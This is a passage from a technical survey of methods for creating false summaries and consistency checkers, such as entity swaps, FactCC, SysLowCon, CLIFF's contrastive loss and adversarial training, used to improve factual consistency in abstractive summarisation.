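4. It keeps a version only if it contains an entity that appears in neither the article nor the reference.

In the reference about the short-eared owl, BART replaced "Flintshire" with "a field in South Yorkshire". This is an extrinsic error, which SwapEnt cannot make.

The filter finds names that don't appear in the article, but a sentence containing such a name can still be true. If the article never mentioned Wales, "Wales" would pass the filter, although Flintshire is in Wales.

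MaskRel extends the method from names to the relations between words. A parser, which analyses grammar, finds pairs of words that depend on each other, and MaskRel masks both. If either word is in a noun phrase that contains a name, it masks the whole phrase. In the owl sentence it masked "emaciated" and "Flintshire", and BART produced an owl found "dead" in "London". MaskRel keeps a version if it contains a grammatical relation that is in neither the article nor the reference, counting synonyms as matches. It can therefore keep false summaries whose names all come from the article, so it can produce intrinsic errors as well as extrinsic ones.

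Because BART isn't given the article, its additions can be off topic. Cao and Wang warn that a summariser may easily recognise such samples as false and learn less from them.

### Letting a language model choose the words to change

MaskEnt needs a tagger to find names, and MaskRel also needs a parser. *CO2Sum* uses a small version of the language model GPT-2 to find the words that carry the facts, whatever their grammatical type. The idea is that a summary should help to predict what comes next in the article, and should help less if an important fact is missing.

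The program deletes spans of up to three words from a reference sentence and repeats this for up to three rounds, which gives many shortened versions. GPT-2 ranks these by how probable they are as text. The program then ranks the best of them again by how well each predicts the article sentence that comes right after the one that best matches the summary. The words left in the top-ranked version are the ones to replace.

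In the library example, the next sentence begins "The money will go towards a new roof". Deleting "on 3 May" from the summary should hardly affect how predictable that sentence is, but deleting "£40,000" should make "The money" harder to predict. The selected version might be "gave Harwick Library £40,000", and the program could then replace the verb as well as the name and the sum.

The program picks each replacement at random from the few article words with the closest embeddings. No later step checks that the result is false or grammatical. The choice of words seems to matter, since *CO2Sum* reports slightly better consistency scores with this method than with replacing only named entities.

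### Finishing a summary from the article

Cao and Wang's next two strategies use the article to generate false summaries. For RegenEnt, the program cuts the reference just before a named entity. A fine-tuned summariser takes the article as input and continues the summary from the remaining words. It samples each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7. The program collects three endings for each cut and keeps those that introduce an entity found in neither the article nor the reference.

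Given the words "found emaciated in", the summariser continued with "Nottinghamshire is now at a wildlife centre to recover". It writes the whole ending, so an error can appear anywhere after the cut, but the filter keeps a summary only if it contains a new name. If the summariser had put the owl in Bettisfield, a place in the article, and added no new name, the program would have discarded the summary even if it was false. RegenEnt's filter therefore favours extrinsic errors, although the summariser works from the article and could also confuse its details.

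RegenRel cuts the reference summary before the first word of a grammatically related pair of words and keeps generated endings that contain a new grammatical relation. This allows intrinsic errors, but it also lets some true summaries through. For example, "The RSPCA is caring for the owl" and "the owl is in the RSPCA's care" mean much the same but have different grammar, so the filter can wrongly count a paraphrase as a new claim.

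Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, combine a model that sees the source with one that does not. They fine-tune a language model on half of the training data, then use it to write false outputs for the other half. At each token, the program decides at random whether to use the fine-tuned model, which reads the source, or the original model, which sees only the words written so far:

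$$y_t^- \sim (1-\alpha_t)\, p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-, x) + \alpha_t\, p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-)$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y_t^-$ is the next token of the false output, and $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about half the tokens come from the model that cannot see the source. Both models write fluently, but the original model shifts the text towards whatever is common in its training data.

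Duong and colleagues show the effect on a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874. With $\alpha$ at 0, the output was correct. At 0.1, it added that Chamberlain was the first governor elected by popular vote, which the table does not support. At 0.5, it described him as the 7th governor, in office from December 1974. At 0.8, it was about a Japanese amateur astronomer. For training, they used values between 0.4 and 0.6.

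The method needs no tagger, parser or filter, and it can produce both kinds of error. Only the noise setting controls whether an output is false. A low setting leaves many outputs true, while a high one makes them irrelevant to the source.

### Collecting the summariser's own mistakes

A fine-tuned summariser already makes errors, which a program could collect if it could tell which summaries contain them. Cao and Wang found that extrinsic errors in names and numbers tend to start with a low-probability token, which suggested a way to detect them. In the sentence about Wayne Rooney's testimonial game, a search for unsupported names would have flagged both the wrong "Manchester City" and the correct "Wayne", since neither was in the article, but "Manchester City" had a probability of 0.10 and "Wayne" 0.92.

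Only the first token is informative, because it largely settles which name the model will write.

The resulting strategy is called SysLowCon, short for system outputs with low confidence. A fine-tuned BART summarises every training article using beam search, which develops several candidate summaries at once. This produces six final candidates per article for XSum and four for CNN/DailyMail. SysLowCon keeps a candidate as a negative sample if the first token of any proper name or number has a probability below 0.21. One sample described an "injured golden owl" found in a former coal mine in Lancashire, but the species and the place were both wrong.

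Cao and Wang chose the threshold by testing it on the summaries they had annotated for errors. They measured its performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of selected summaries that contain an error, and recall is the share of summaries with errors that the rule selects. The F1 scores were 73.99% on XSum and 40.49% on CNN/DailyMail.

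Precision matters more than recall here, because missing an error only loses a possible sample, while selecting a correct summary creates a mislabelled negative. An F1 of 40.49 only narrows the range of possible precision. If precision and recall were equal, about 60% of the selected summaries would be mislabelled, and if the rule caught every error, about 75% would be. Precision could reach 80% only if the rule missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

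The XSum score is also less impressive than it looks. Since 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries contained an extrinsic error, a rule that flagged every summary as wrong would have at least 58.7% precision and perfect recall. If F1 counts whole summaries, that rule would also score about 74.

The low score on CNN/DailyMail may be partly because errors are rarer there and the summaries are longer. A correct name can have a low probability because the model could have started the sentence in several good ways. If each correct name had a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a correct summary with ten names would have about a 40% chance of being flagged by mistake.

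Wang, Ladhak and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*, had three crowd workers read each of SysLowCon's samples with its article and decide by majority whether the article supported it. They judged 60% of the supposedly false summaries to be supported for 100 XSum articles, compared with 40% on Gigaword and 39% on WikiHow. One XSum reference said that business leaders in Wales wanted a taskforce on the result of the Brexit referendum. The "false" summary said that business leaders wanted a taskforce to deal with Brexit, which is vaguer but seems true.

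These crowd workers accepted 64% of the summaries that an ordinary BART wrote for XSum test articles, so they were probably more lenient than Cao and Wang's annotators. Even so, the threshold seems to have selected summaries that were hardly less accurate than usual. SysLowCon was still among Cao and Wang's most effective strategies on XSum, so a method can apparently help even when many of its labels are wrong.

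Huang and colleagues replace the probability threshold with annotations from a stronger model, GPT-4o. A language model summarises the training articles, and GPT-4o marks the spans in each summary that the article does not support. Summaries with marked spans are used as negative samples and the rest as positive samples. This avoids XSum's unreliable references, but a false summary becomes a positive sample if GPT-4o misses all its errors.

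Another approach compares summaries without calling either one false. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses several automatic scores to decide which of two summaries is more consistent. The losing summary only has to be worse than the winner, so a true summary can lose without necessarily being mislabelled.

### Summarising an altered or invented source

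Wang and colleagues' own method produces false summaries by running a summariser on the wrong document. They first train a model to do summarisation in reverse, expanding a summary into a full article. This model has to invent details, because a summary contains too little information to reconstruct the original. An ordinary summariser then summarises the invented article, and the result becomes a negative sample for the original article.

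A model trained on an article may reproduce its reference summary. Wang and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and make the negatives for each part with models trained on the other four. They also discard the 10% of outputs that need the fewest edits to match their references. On WikiHow, whose short summaries are easier to reproduce by accident, they discard 20%.

Crowd workers judged 19% of these negatives to be supported on XSum, compared with 60% for SysLowCon. On Gigaword and WikiHow, they judged 34% and 32% to be supported. The labels were therefore right more often, but about a third were still wrong on Gigaword and WikiHow. This is partly because the edit filter measures differences in wording, not meaning. Even the example that Wang and colleagues use to introduce the method is doubtful. The article says that Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, and the opposition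 leader will sign a deal. The negative sample says that they "reached deal to end crisis", which may well be true.

The method doesn't depend on names, so it suits how-to articles and other texts with few names. It can also produce several kinds of error in one summary. But if the invented article differs too much from the real one, the summary may have a completely different emphasis, and a model could learn to reject it for its emphasis rather than its factual errors.

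*CONFIT* alters the source instead of inventing one, and aims each alteration at a particular error. Its researchers examined summaries of 19 messenger conversations by four models and sorted the errors into eight types. About 45% were either missing information or wrong references, such as a pronoun or name that points to the wrong person. They then designed five kinds of negative sample:

| What the program changes | How it makes the negative | Error it is meant to reduce |
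|---|---|---|
| Nouns in the reference | Swaps them with each other | Wrong person or object |
| Verbs in the reference | Swaps them with each other | Wrong circumstances, and sometimes wrong tense or certainty |
| Numbers and years in the conversation | Masks them, then summarises | Wrong date or other circumstance |
| Sentences in the conversation | Deletes 30% at random, then summarises | Missing information |
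| Mentions of the same person or thing in the conversation | Masks them and has BART fill the gaps, then summarises | Wrong person |

*CONFIT* does not describe a filter, and deleting lines from a conversation, in particular, can leave a summary true. In one conversation, Hannah asks Amanda for Betty's number, and Amanda can't find it and suggests asking Larry. If the program deletes the lines about Larry, the summariser may write only that Amanda can't find the number. This is incomplete, but the conversation supports it. Training against this summary may encourage fuller summaries, but it is mislabelled as a negative if the aim is factual consistency.

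Another method leaves the source intact and weakens the model's ability to use it. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) does this for questions about documents by switching off retrieval heads, the parts of a language model that fetch information from the input. The model then writes less faithful answers, which serve as negatives. In a comparison of two sizes of Llama 2, each model learned more from its own negatives than from the other's, probably because its own were closer to the errors it tends to make.

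### Asking a language model to falsify a summary

Newer models can follow a plain instruction to introduce an error. Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write three good summaries of each conversation. In a second prompt, they asked it to change parts of each summary so that it contradicted the conversation, and to explain the errors. They found that asking for the explanation improved the false summaries.

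The model can change a name, a verb, a cause or the order of events, so the method is not limited to a fixed list of errors. Each false summary starts from a true one written by the same model, which keeps the two similar in style and length. Otherwise, a summariser could learn to tell them apart by those features without checking any facts.

Zhu and colleagues checked only the true summaries. Random samples of 200 from each of two datasets had average AlignScores of 0.90 and 0.92 out of 1. No filter removes summaries that were intended to be false but kept the original meaning. The instruction makes an error likely, but it is unknown how often the model failed to produce one.

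In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) use a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and divide the work into two steps. They first find the entities in a reference summary with spaCy and ask the model for a "close but different value" for each. This is an entity swap in which the language model supplies the replacements, so they need not come from the article or the training set. Because the prompt contains only the list of entities, the model lacks context and could return another name for the same person.

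In the second step, the model rewrites one or more sentences of the altered summary. It is prompted to preserve the meaning but also invited to add "relevant details or insights". The model receives only the sentence, so any detail it adds is a guess. The guess may be correct, but the summary usually already contains a wrong value from the first step.

Lakara and colleagues warn against rewriting too much of a summary to make it false. The true summary keeps its original wording while the false one takes on Llama's, so a model trained on both could learn to avoid Llama's style instead of factual errors. In their tests on a small model, rewriting one sentence worked better than rewriting half or more of the sentences.

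### How the methods compare

The table also includes SwapEnt for comparison. The fluency entries are based on how each method works and on published examples, because researchers have rarely measured the fluency of their negative samples.

| Method | Errors covered | Fluency | Certainty that the summary is false | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwapEnt | Intrinsic, names and numbers | Usually good | Fairly high, but no check of meaning | A tagger |
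| MaskEnt, MaskRel | Mostly extrinsic; MaskRel also covers relations | Good, but can leave the subject | Fairly high for new names, lower for new relations | Running BART, plus a tagger or parser |
| RegenEnt, RegenRel | Mostly extrinsic; RegenRel also covers relations | Good | As above, though paraphrases can pass | Running a trained summariser |
| SysLowCon | Whatever the summariser gets wrong, mainly extrinsic | Same as the summariser | Low: judges found 60% supported on XSum | Running a summariser, plus annotation to set the threshold |
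| *CO2Sum* | Mostly intrinsic, any type of word | Uneven, as it replaces single words | Unmeasured; synonyms are a risk | Many GPT-2 scores per summary |
| *CONFIT* | Several types specific to conversation | Poor for some noun and verb swaps | Unmeasured; low for deletions | Running a summariser and BART |
| Wang and colleagues | Both, including invented events | Good | Moderate to high: judges found 19% to 34% supported | Training ten extra models |
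| Zhu and colleagues | Both, with no fixed list | Good | Probably high, but unmeasured | Six requests to a commercial model per conversation |
| Duong and colleagues | Both | Good at moderate noise | Depends on the noise setting | Fine-tuning on half the data, then running two models |
| Lakara and colleagues | Both | Good | High for changed values, lower for added detail | Running an eight-billion-parameter model |
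| Huang and colleagues | Whatever the summariser gets wrong | Same as the summariser | As good as GPT-4o's labels | A GPT-4o check of every summary |

Collecting a model's own outputs gives the most natural errors, but these are also the hardest to identify. Deliberately changing a summary makes an error more likely, but the person or program that designs the change also determines the kind of error. Prompting a capable model eases this trade-off because it can make many kinds of change on request. The results still need checking, which the same kind of model could do.

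The computing required is a weaker reason to choose between them than it once was. Wang and colleagues trained five models to invent articles and five to summarise them, each for about two hours on four graphics processors. Zhu and colleagues trained no extra models, but made about 144,000 requests for 24,000 conversations. Half of the requests produced true summaries, which would be useful for training even without the false ones.

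## Training a separate checker on corrupted sentences

Researchers can also use true and false summaries to train a second model, a checker, which reads a document and a summary and estimates whether they agree. Training the checker doesn't change the summariser, so one checker can work with many summarisers. But the checker only produces a score, so to get better summaries, researchers have to use that score to select training data, choose between drafts, reward the summariser or guide corrections. The checker's mistakes then carry over into the result.

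### How FactCC learns to find errors

When Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC, no large set of summaries labelled for consistency existed, and paying people to label one would have cost too much. Their program therefore labels sentences automatically. Sentences sampled from articles, and their paraphrases, are labelled consistent, and versions with a swap or a negation are labelled inconsistent. The program then repeats or deletes random words to add noise, without changing the labels.

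Without the paraphrases, every consistent example would be an article sentence with a little noise, and a checker could do well by looking for near-exact copies. The noise is included because summarisers of the time sometimes repeated or dropped words, and a checker shouldn't treat those slips as factual errors. The noise can also make a label wrong, for example by deleting "not" and reversing the meaning of a sentence.

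The program made 1,003,355 examples from CNN/DailyMail articles, of which 50.2% were inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues used them to fine-tune BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text. BERT reads the whole article together with one sentence, and a final layer classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent. The checker needs the whole article because a summary sentence can combine several parts of it and a pronoun in one sentence may refer to someone named in another.

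### What FactCC catches and misses

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences that summarisation models had generated. They labelled the sentences themselves because crowd workers disagreed too often. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) later used the same test set in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* and reported 441 consistent examples and 62 inconsistent ones. A checker that called every sentence consistent would therefore be right 88% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on the two groups, which would give the same checker a score of 50%.

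FactCC's balanced accuracy was 74.15%. The same BERT model scored 51.51% when trained on MNLI, a general dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether the second follows from the first, and 52.07% when trained on a fact-checking dataset. Artificial errors from the right kind of text were thus far more useful here than human-labelled data from elsewhere.

FactCC also had an F1 score of 0.51. The two scores and the group sizes imply that it caught 36 of the 62 errors and wrongly flagged 43 of the 441 consistent sentences, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

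In a second test, each article sentence came with one true and one false claim, and the checker had to give the true claim the higher score. FactCC ranked 30.0% of the pairs incorrectly, compared with 35.9% for BERT trained on general inference data and 32.4% for the best earlier model. FactCC's lead was much smaller than in the first test.

The program that corrupts a sentence can record where the sentence came from and which words it changed. Kryściński and colleagues used this information to train FactCCX, a variant that also marks the relevant passage in the article and the suspect words in the claim. Its balanced accuracy was 72.88%, slightly lower than the original model's. When crowd workers could see its highlights, they took an average of 178 seconds to judge a claim instead of 225, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25, where zero is chance. Agreement was still low, and some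 of the rise may come from workers following the same highlights.

Most of the errors FactCC missed went against common sense. People spot these easily, but rules that produce them for training are hard to write. FactCC also checks each summary sentence separately, so it misses errors that depend on two sentences together, such as events in an impossible order.

### Filtering, reranking, rewarding and correcting

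Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), in *X-FACTOR*, compared three ways of using a checker to improve PEGASUS's summaries on XSum. For filtering, they fine-tuned PEGASUS only on references that the checker scored above a threshold. For reranking, they had a fine-tuned PEGASUS write ten summaries of each article and kept the highest-scoring one. For correction, they took the best and worst of ten summaries of each training article and trained a second model to turn the worst into the best.

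The table shows the results with FactCC as the guide. Three other checkers scored the same summaries. FactGraph also represents the meaning of a text as a graph, while SummaC and ANLI rely on inference data. For all scores, higher is better.

| Use of FactCC | ROUGE-1 | FactCC | FactGraph | SummaC | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.6 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 75.9 |
| Filtering | 42.0 | 44.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 66.7 |
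| Reranking | 43.6 | 45.1 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 76.0 |
| Correction | 44.4 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 66.5 |

Reranking raised the FactCC score by 12.5 points but barely changed the other checkers' scores. Choosing the summary with the highest FactCC score is bound to raise that score, whether or not the summary is more accurate. Filtering and correction did better on FactGraph but lost about nine points on ANLI. On CNN/DailyMail, reranking with FactCC also raised the other checkers' scores (FactGraph's rose from 78.0 to 80.5), while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 36.6.

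Filtering can discard most of the training data. When Chaudhury and colleagues used ANLI to filter examples, even the loosest threshold they tried left only 6,925. One model trained this way summarised an article about atrocities in South Sudan by writing that the civil war "is spiralling out of control". The article supports this claim, but the summary leaves out nearly everything else the article reports.

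A checker can also supply a reward during training. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) starts with a summariser already trained with cross-entropy. The summariser writes a summary, a checker trained on inference data scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The resulting summaries were more consistent and more concise than those of strong competing methods. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, also trained a summariser on checkers' scores, and human judges found its summaries more factual.

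Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Factual Relation Discrimination for Factuality-oriented Abstractive Summarization*, argue that checkers are not accurate enough for rewards to teach a model the facts in a document. This objection is strongest for a checker like FactCC, because a summariser trained against a checker that misses two errors in five can raise its reward by making more of the errors the checker misses.

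### Ranking summaries with swapped names

Reranking only helps if one of the drafts is right, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make new candidates by entity swap in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. If a summary contains a name or number that isn't in the article, their program replaces it with each article entity of the same type in turn. A trained ranker then scores these candidates and the original, and the program selects the one with the highest score.

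The ranker is a BART model with an extra layer that outputs a score. Its positive samples are XSum references whose entities all appear in the article, and its negatives are the same references after a swap. With $\hat{y}_+$ as the score of the true summary and $\hat{y}_-$ as the score of the false one, the loss is

$$L = L_{XE}(\hat{y}_+, 1) + L_{XE}(\hat{y}_-, 0) + \max(0,\; \hat{y}_- - \hat{y}_+ + \gamma)$$

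The first two terms are cross-entropy losses that push the true summary's score towards 1 and the false one's towards 0. The last term is zero when the true summary's score is higher by at least the margin $\gamma$. With a margin of 0.1, scores of 0.80 and 0.75 add a penalty of 0.05. This term matters because the candidates differ by only a few words, and Chen and colleagues found that models trained on general inference data could not separate them well.

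The method changed 13.3% of BART's summaries on the XSum test set. Expert annotators compared 95 of the changed summaries with the originals:

| | Faithful | Extrinsic error | Intrinsic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's summary | 23.8% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| After the swap | 59.5% | 9.2% | 29.1% |

Among the summaries that changed, the share that were faithful rose by about 36 points, which would be a gain of nearly five points across the whole test set. Many of the remaining errors became intrinsic, because the ranker can only choose from entities in the article. For example, BART correctly wrote that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, had died at 87. The article didn't give his age, so the ranker replaced 87 with 39, a number that did appear in the article.

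Chen and colleagues also used the ranker to detect hallucinations in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Chen and colleagues describe its precision as consistently high, at 80% to 88% depending on the summariser. Flagging every summary would have been nearly as precise, though, because 73% to 79% of them contained a hallucination.

### Correctors trained on corrupted summaries

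A corrector rewrites a faulty summary instead of choosing between candidates. Cao and colleagues corrupted 30% of the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, mostly with the kinds of swap used in FactCC, and trained BART to produce the original reference from the article and the possibly corrupted summary. Training on the uncorrupted references teaches the model to leave correct summaries unchanged.

The corrector restored the exact reference in 62.13% of cases with artificial errors. On FactCC's test set of real outputs, it fixed only 11 of the 62 inconsistent summaries and introduced errors into 5 of the 441 consistent ones, so the number of faulty summaries fell from 62 to 56. In one failure, a summary said that 147 people, including 142 students, were in critical condition, when the 147 had died. The corrector changed the total to 19, the correct number of critical cases, but left "including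 142 students" unchanged.

*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) presents RFEC, a system that scores how likely each entity in a summary is to be wrong, then replaces suspect entities with the best match from the most relevant article sentences. It leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, which makes it over four times as fast as a BART corrector. Its accuracy was 91% on a test set in which half the summaries had an artificial swap, but on the real outputs it fixed only 7 of the 62 errors and introduced errors into 2 correct summaries. The artificial errors were probably too easy, because the replacement names came from anywhere in the dataset.

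*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) trains a corrector on errors that a language model wrote by filling gaps, which are more varied than swaps. The corrector improved the consistency of summaries from nine models, but it often rewrote correct summaries too. On CNN/DailyMail, it therefore works better if a checker first picks out the summaries that need correcting.

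### Energy functions

Zeng, Yin and colleagues, in *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions*, train the checker and the summariser together. Their checker computes an energy, a number that should be low for a consistent summary and high for an inconsistent one. Unlike a probability, an energy doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1 or add up to one over all possible texts. It can adjust the summariser's own probabilities:

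$$P(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{summariser}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x, y)}$$

An inconsistent summary can then have a low probability even if each of its words was likely. Training penalises true summaries with an energy above −10 and false ones with an energy below −5, while cross-entropy training of the summariser continues. To write a summary, the system produces several varied drafts and reranks them by energy alone, ignoring the summariser's probability. Cao and Wang's CLIFF also trains on true and false summaries, but it doesn't use its discriminator after training.

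The energy has three parts, which measure whether the summary agrees with the source, whether it is true in the world and whether its sentences agree with each other. During training, the first part compares the summary with the reference summary, so it treats unsupported details in XSum's references as correct.

Zeng and colleagues measured faithfulness with FEQA, which generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the article. On XSum, the energy method scored 30.3, compared with 29.1 for ordinary BART and 25.3 for CLIFF. On CNN/DailyMail, it scored 41.9, compared with 18.1 for BART, 21.3 for CLIFF and 30.9 for the human-written references. FEQA requires an exact match between answers, so it may reward copying from the article, which could explain part of the large gain on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-L fell by 1.4 points on XSum and 0.5 on CNN/DailyMail.

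### Checkers that replaced FactCC

*SummaC* (2021) tested checkers on six datasets of human judgements. FactCC's balanced accuracy was 75.9% on its own dataset but only 62.8% on average, and it was close to chance on XSum. The best checker, SummaC-Conv, averaged 74.4% and scored 89.5% on FactCC's dataset. It uses a model trained on general inference data. Models of this kind had barely beaten chance in Kryściński and colleagues' experiment, where they were given a whole article at once. SummaC-Conv instead compares individual sentences, as in the inference data. FactCC was much faster, processing 13,900 documents a minute compared with SummaC-Conv's 433.

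FactCC looks better in Chaudhury and colleagues' comparison with human labels. It scored a randomly chosen consistent summary higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one 84% of the time, compared with 92% for SummaC and 37% for ROUGE-L. But they pooled labels from several datasets, including FactCC's own. XSum summaries contain more errors than CNN/DailyMail ones, so a checker could do fairly well just by recognising which dataset a summary came from.

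Later researchers mostly kept the idea of training on artificial data but replaced the rules used to create it. *Falsesum* (2022) trains a model to insert the kinds of mistakes summarisers make into reference summaries, without changing their style or length. *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) hides key information in both the article and the reference summary, then has a model write a summary from what is left. Checkers trained on these generated summaries generally did better than earlier ones across seven test sets.

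*TrueTeacher* (2023) replaces corrupted summaries with ones written by various summarisation models, so the errors are real. A large language model labels each summary as consistent or not, and a smaller checker is trained on these labels. The published dataset contains 1.4 million of them. Some labels are wrong, but the smaller checker did better than the model that produced them, so it did not simply copy that model's mistakes. *MiniCheck* (2024) returned to artificial errors, but used advanced language models to write the training data.

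In *PrefixNLI* (2025), Harary, Hirsch and colleagues used both kinds of data to build a checker for unfinished sentences. They took inconsistent summaries from TrueTeacher's data and had GPT-4 find the first error in each. The text before the error became a consistent example, and any version that included the error became an inconsistent one. They also added summaries in which GPT-4 had planted subtle errors.

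This checker works while the summariser is writing. For each likely next token, it estimates the probability $p$ that the text so far, with that token added, agrees with the article. If $p$ is below 0.5, the token's score $\ell$ falls:

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \lambda \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one example, the penalty made the summariser correctly name a former goalkeeper as "Nicky" instead of "Jeremy".

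With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of sentences that a version of MiniCheck judged to be supported rose from 81.5% to 87.0% on XSum and from 87.9% to 90.8% on CNN/DailyMail. Ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose. ROUGE-L stayed almost the same, and generating summaries took about 1.4 times as long. The method requires the model's token scores, which many commercial models don't provide.

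*FaithLens* (2025), another eight-billion-parameter model, also explains its verdicts. It averages 86.4 on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 11 tests, compared with 86.1 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 does better on CNN/DailyMail (87.9 to 84.9), but FaithLens does better on XSum (79.0 to 72.7), the test on which both models score lowest.

### Adversarial training

The checkers above train on false examples that someone has prepared in advance. In adversarial training, the false examples come from an opponent that is also learning. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a summary is genuine, and a summariser $G$ tries to write summaries that pass:

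$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x, y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(x, G(x)))]$$

Here $x$ is the article and $y$ is a genuine summary. The discriminator raises this value by telling the two kinds of summary apart, and the summariser lowers it by making that harder.

Several papers use "adversarial" more loosely. *FRSUM* (2022) has a "factual adversarial loss", which penalises a summariser when a false alternative comes too close in probability to the correct words. *Gradient-Based Adversarial Factual Consistency Evaluation for Abstractive Summarization*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, uses the word for the artificial data that trains its checker. Neither paper has a summariser and a discriminator compete.

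Liu, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a summariser and a discriminator against each other. Their discriminator separates machine-written summaries from references, rather than true summaries from false ones. A summariser can get its output classified as a reference by imitating the references' style, which on XSum would include adding details that the article doesn't support.

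Adversarial training aimed at factual consistency is rare. The main example is LASum, from *Adversarial Fine-Grained Fact Graph for Factuality-Oriented Abstractive Summarization* (2022). LASum represents the facts in the article and the summary as graphs and uses adversarial learning to make the summariser learn them. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues on CNN/DailyMail, LASum scored higher than BART on two automatic measures of consistency, FactCC (82.4 against 49.6) and DAE (82.5 against 72.8), but slightly lower on ROUGE-L (40.1 against 40.6). The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the graphs from that of the adversarial training.

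Gao and colleagues' own model, DASum, has a discriminator that helps the summariser instead of opposing it. They corrupt half of the training summaries with swaps and negations. While learning to write summaries, the model learns to judge whether grammatical relations in each training summary are right or wrong, such as the link between "died" and a date. DASum raised the FactCC score to 60.2 and ROUGE-L to 41.0. FactCC was trained on similar swaps, so its score may exaggerate the improvement.

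*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent case of two models competing, though it doesn't involve a summariser. It trains a checker against a generator that writes false answers to questions about documents. The checker judges each answer ten times, and the generator gets a larger reward the less often the checker catches the error. If the checker never catches it, the generator gets no reward, which discourages errors that are too hard to learn from.

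At first the generator could earn a reward by writing a true answer, which the checker would rightly accept. Yang and colleagues therefore give a reward only if the generated answer omits the known correct answer or contains a name that appears in neither the question nor the documents. They read ten answers from each version of the generator and found that nine were false with this rule and a penalty for empty answers, compared with none without the rule.

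They also tested whether the generator needs to keep learning. A four-billion-parameter checker started at 82.5 on LLM-AggreFact. Trained against an improving generator, it reached 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two, still below FaithLens. Trained against a fixed generator, it did nearly as well after one round, reaching 83.3, but fell to 73.6 after the second, well below its starting score.

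## Contrastive and unlikelihood training of the summariser

Researchers can use false summaries to train the summariser itself instead of a separate checker, either by adding a term to the cross-entropy loss or by telling the model which kind of summary to write. The trained summariser then needs no second model and writes as fast as before.

### CLIFF's contrastive loss

A contrastive loss draws the internal representations of true summaries together and pushes those of false summaries away. It needs at least two true summaries of each article, but the datasets usually supply only one. Cao and Wang tried to create a second by substituting synonyms, by having a language model replace random words, and by translating the reference into German and back. Translation preserved the meaning best. After discarding translations with new names or altered quotations, they had 182,114 summaries for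 XSum and 91,468 for CNN/DailyMail.

For each article, CLIFF trains on the true summaries and a random selection of false ones, five for XSum and four for CNN/DailyMail. The summariser reads the article, then processes each summary token by token as if it were writing it. At each position the decoder, the part of the model that writes, produces a list of numbers called a state, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. CLIFF averages the last layer's states over all the tokens in the summary and passes the average through a small extra network with one hidden layer. The output, $h_i$, represents summary $y_i$.

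For two true summaries of the same article, $y_i$ and $y_j$, the loss has the term

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of $h_i$ and $h_j$, which ranges from −1 when they point in opposite directions to 1 when they point in the same direction. The sum in the denominator runs over all the article's summaries except $y_i$, both true and false. The temperature $\tau$, which Cao and Wang set to 1.0, controls how much differences in similarity count. The fraction is the other true summary $y_j$'s share of that sum, and the loss falls as the share rises. The article's loss sums these terms over every pair of true summaries, in both orders, and divides by the number of pairs.

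Training minimises this loss together with cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda L_{\text{con}}$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $L_{\text{con}}$ is the sum of the contrastive losses over all articles, and the weight $\lambda$ is 1.0.

If an article has a reference and one translation, its loss has two terms, because each summary serves once as $y_i$. The formula as written cannot apply to an article whose translation Cao and Wang discarded, because that article has no pair of true summaries. If each article has at most one translation, the contrastive term covers 89% of XSum's training articles but only 32% of CNN/DailyMail's.

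The translation is especially useful against entity swaps, because a swapped summary shares nearly all its words with the reference, while the translation may differ in many. To lower the loss, the model has to represent the reference as closer to a reworded true summary than to an almost identical false one, which it can't do by comparing wording.

### A worked example and the effect of temperature

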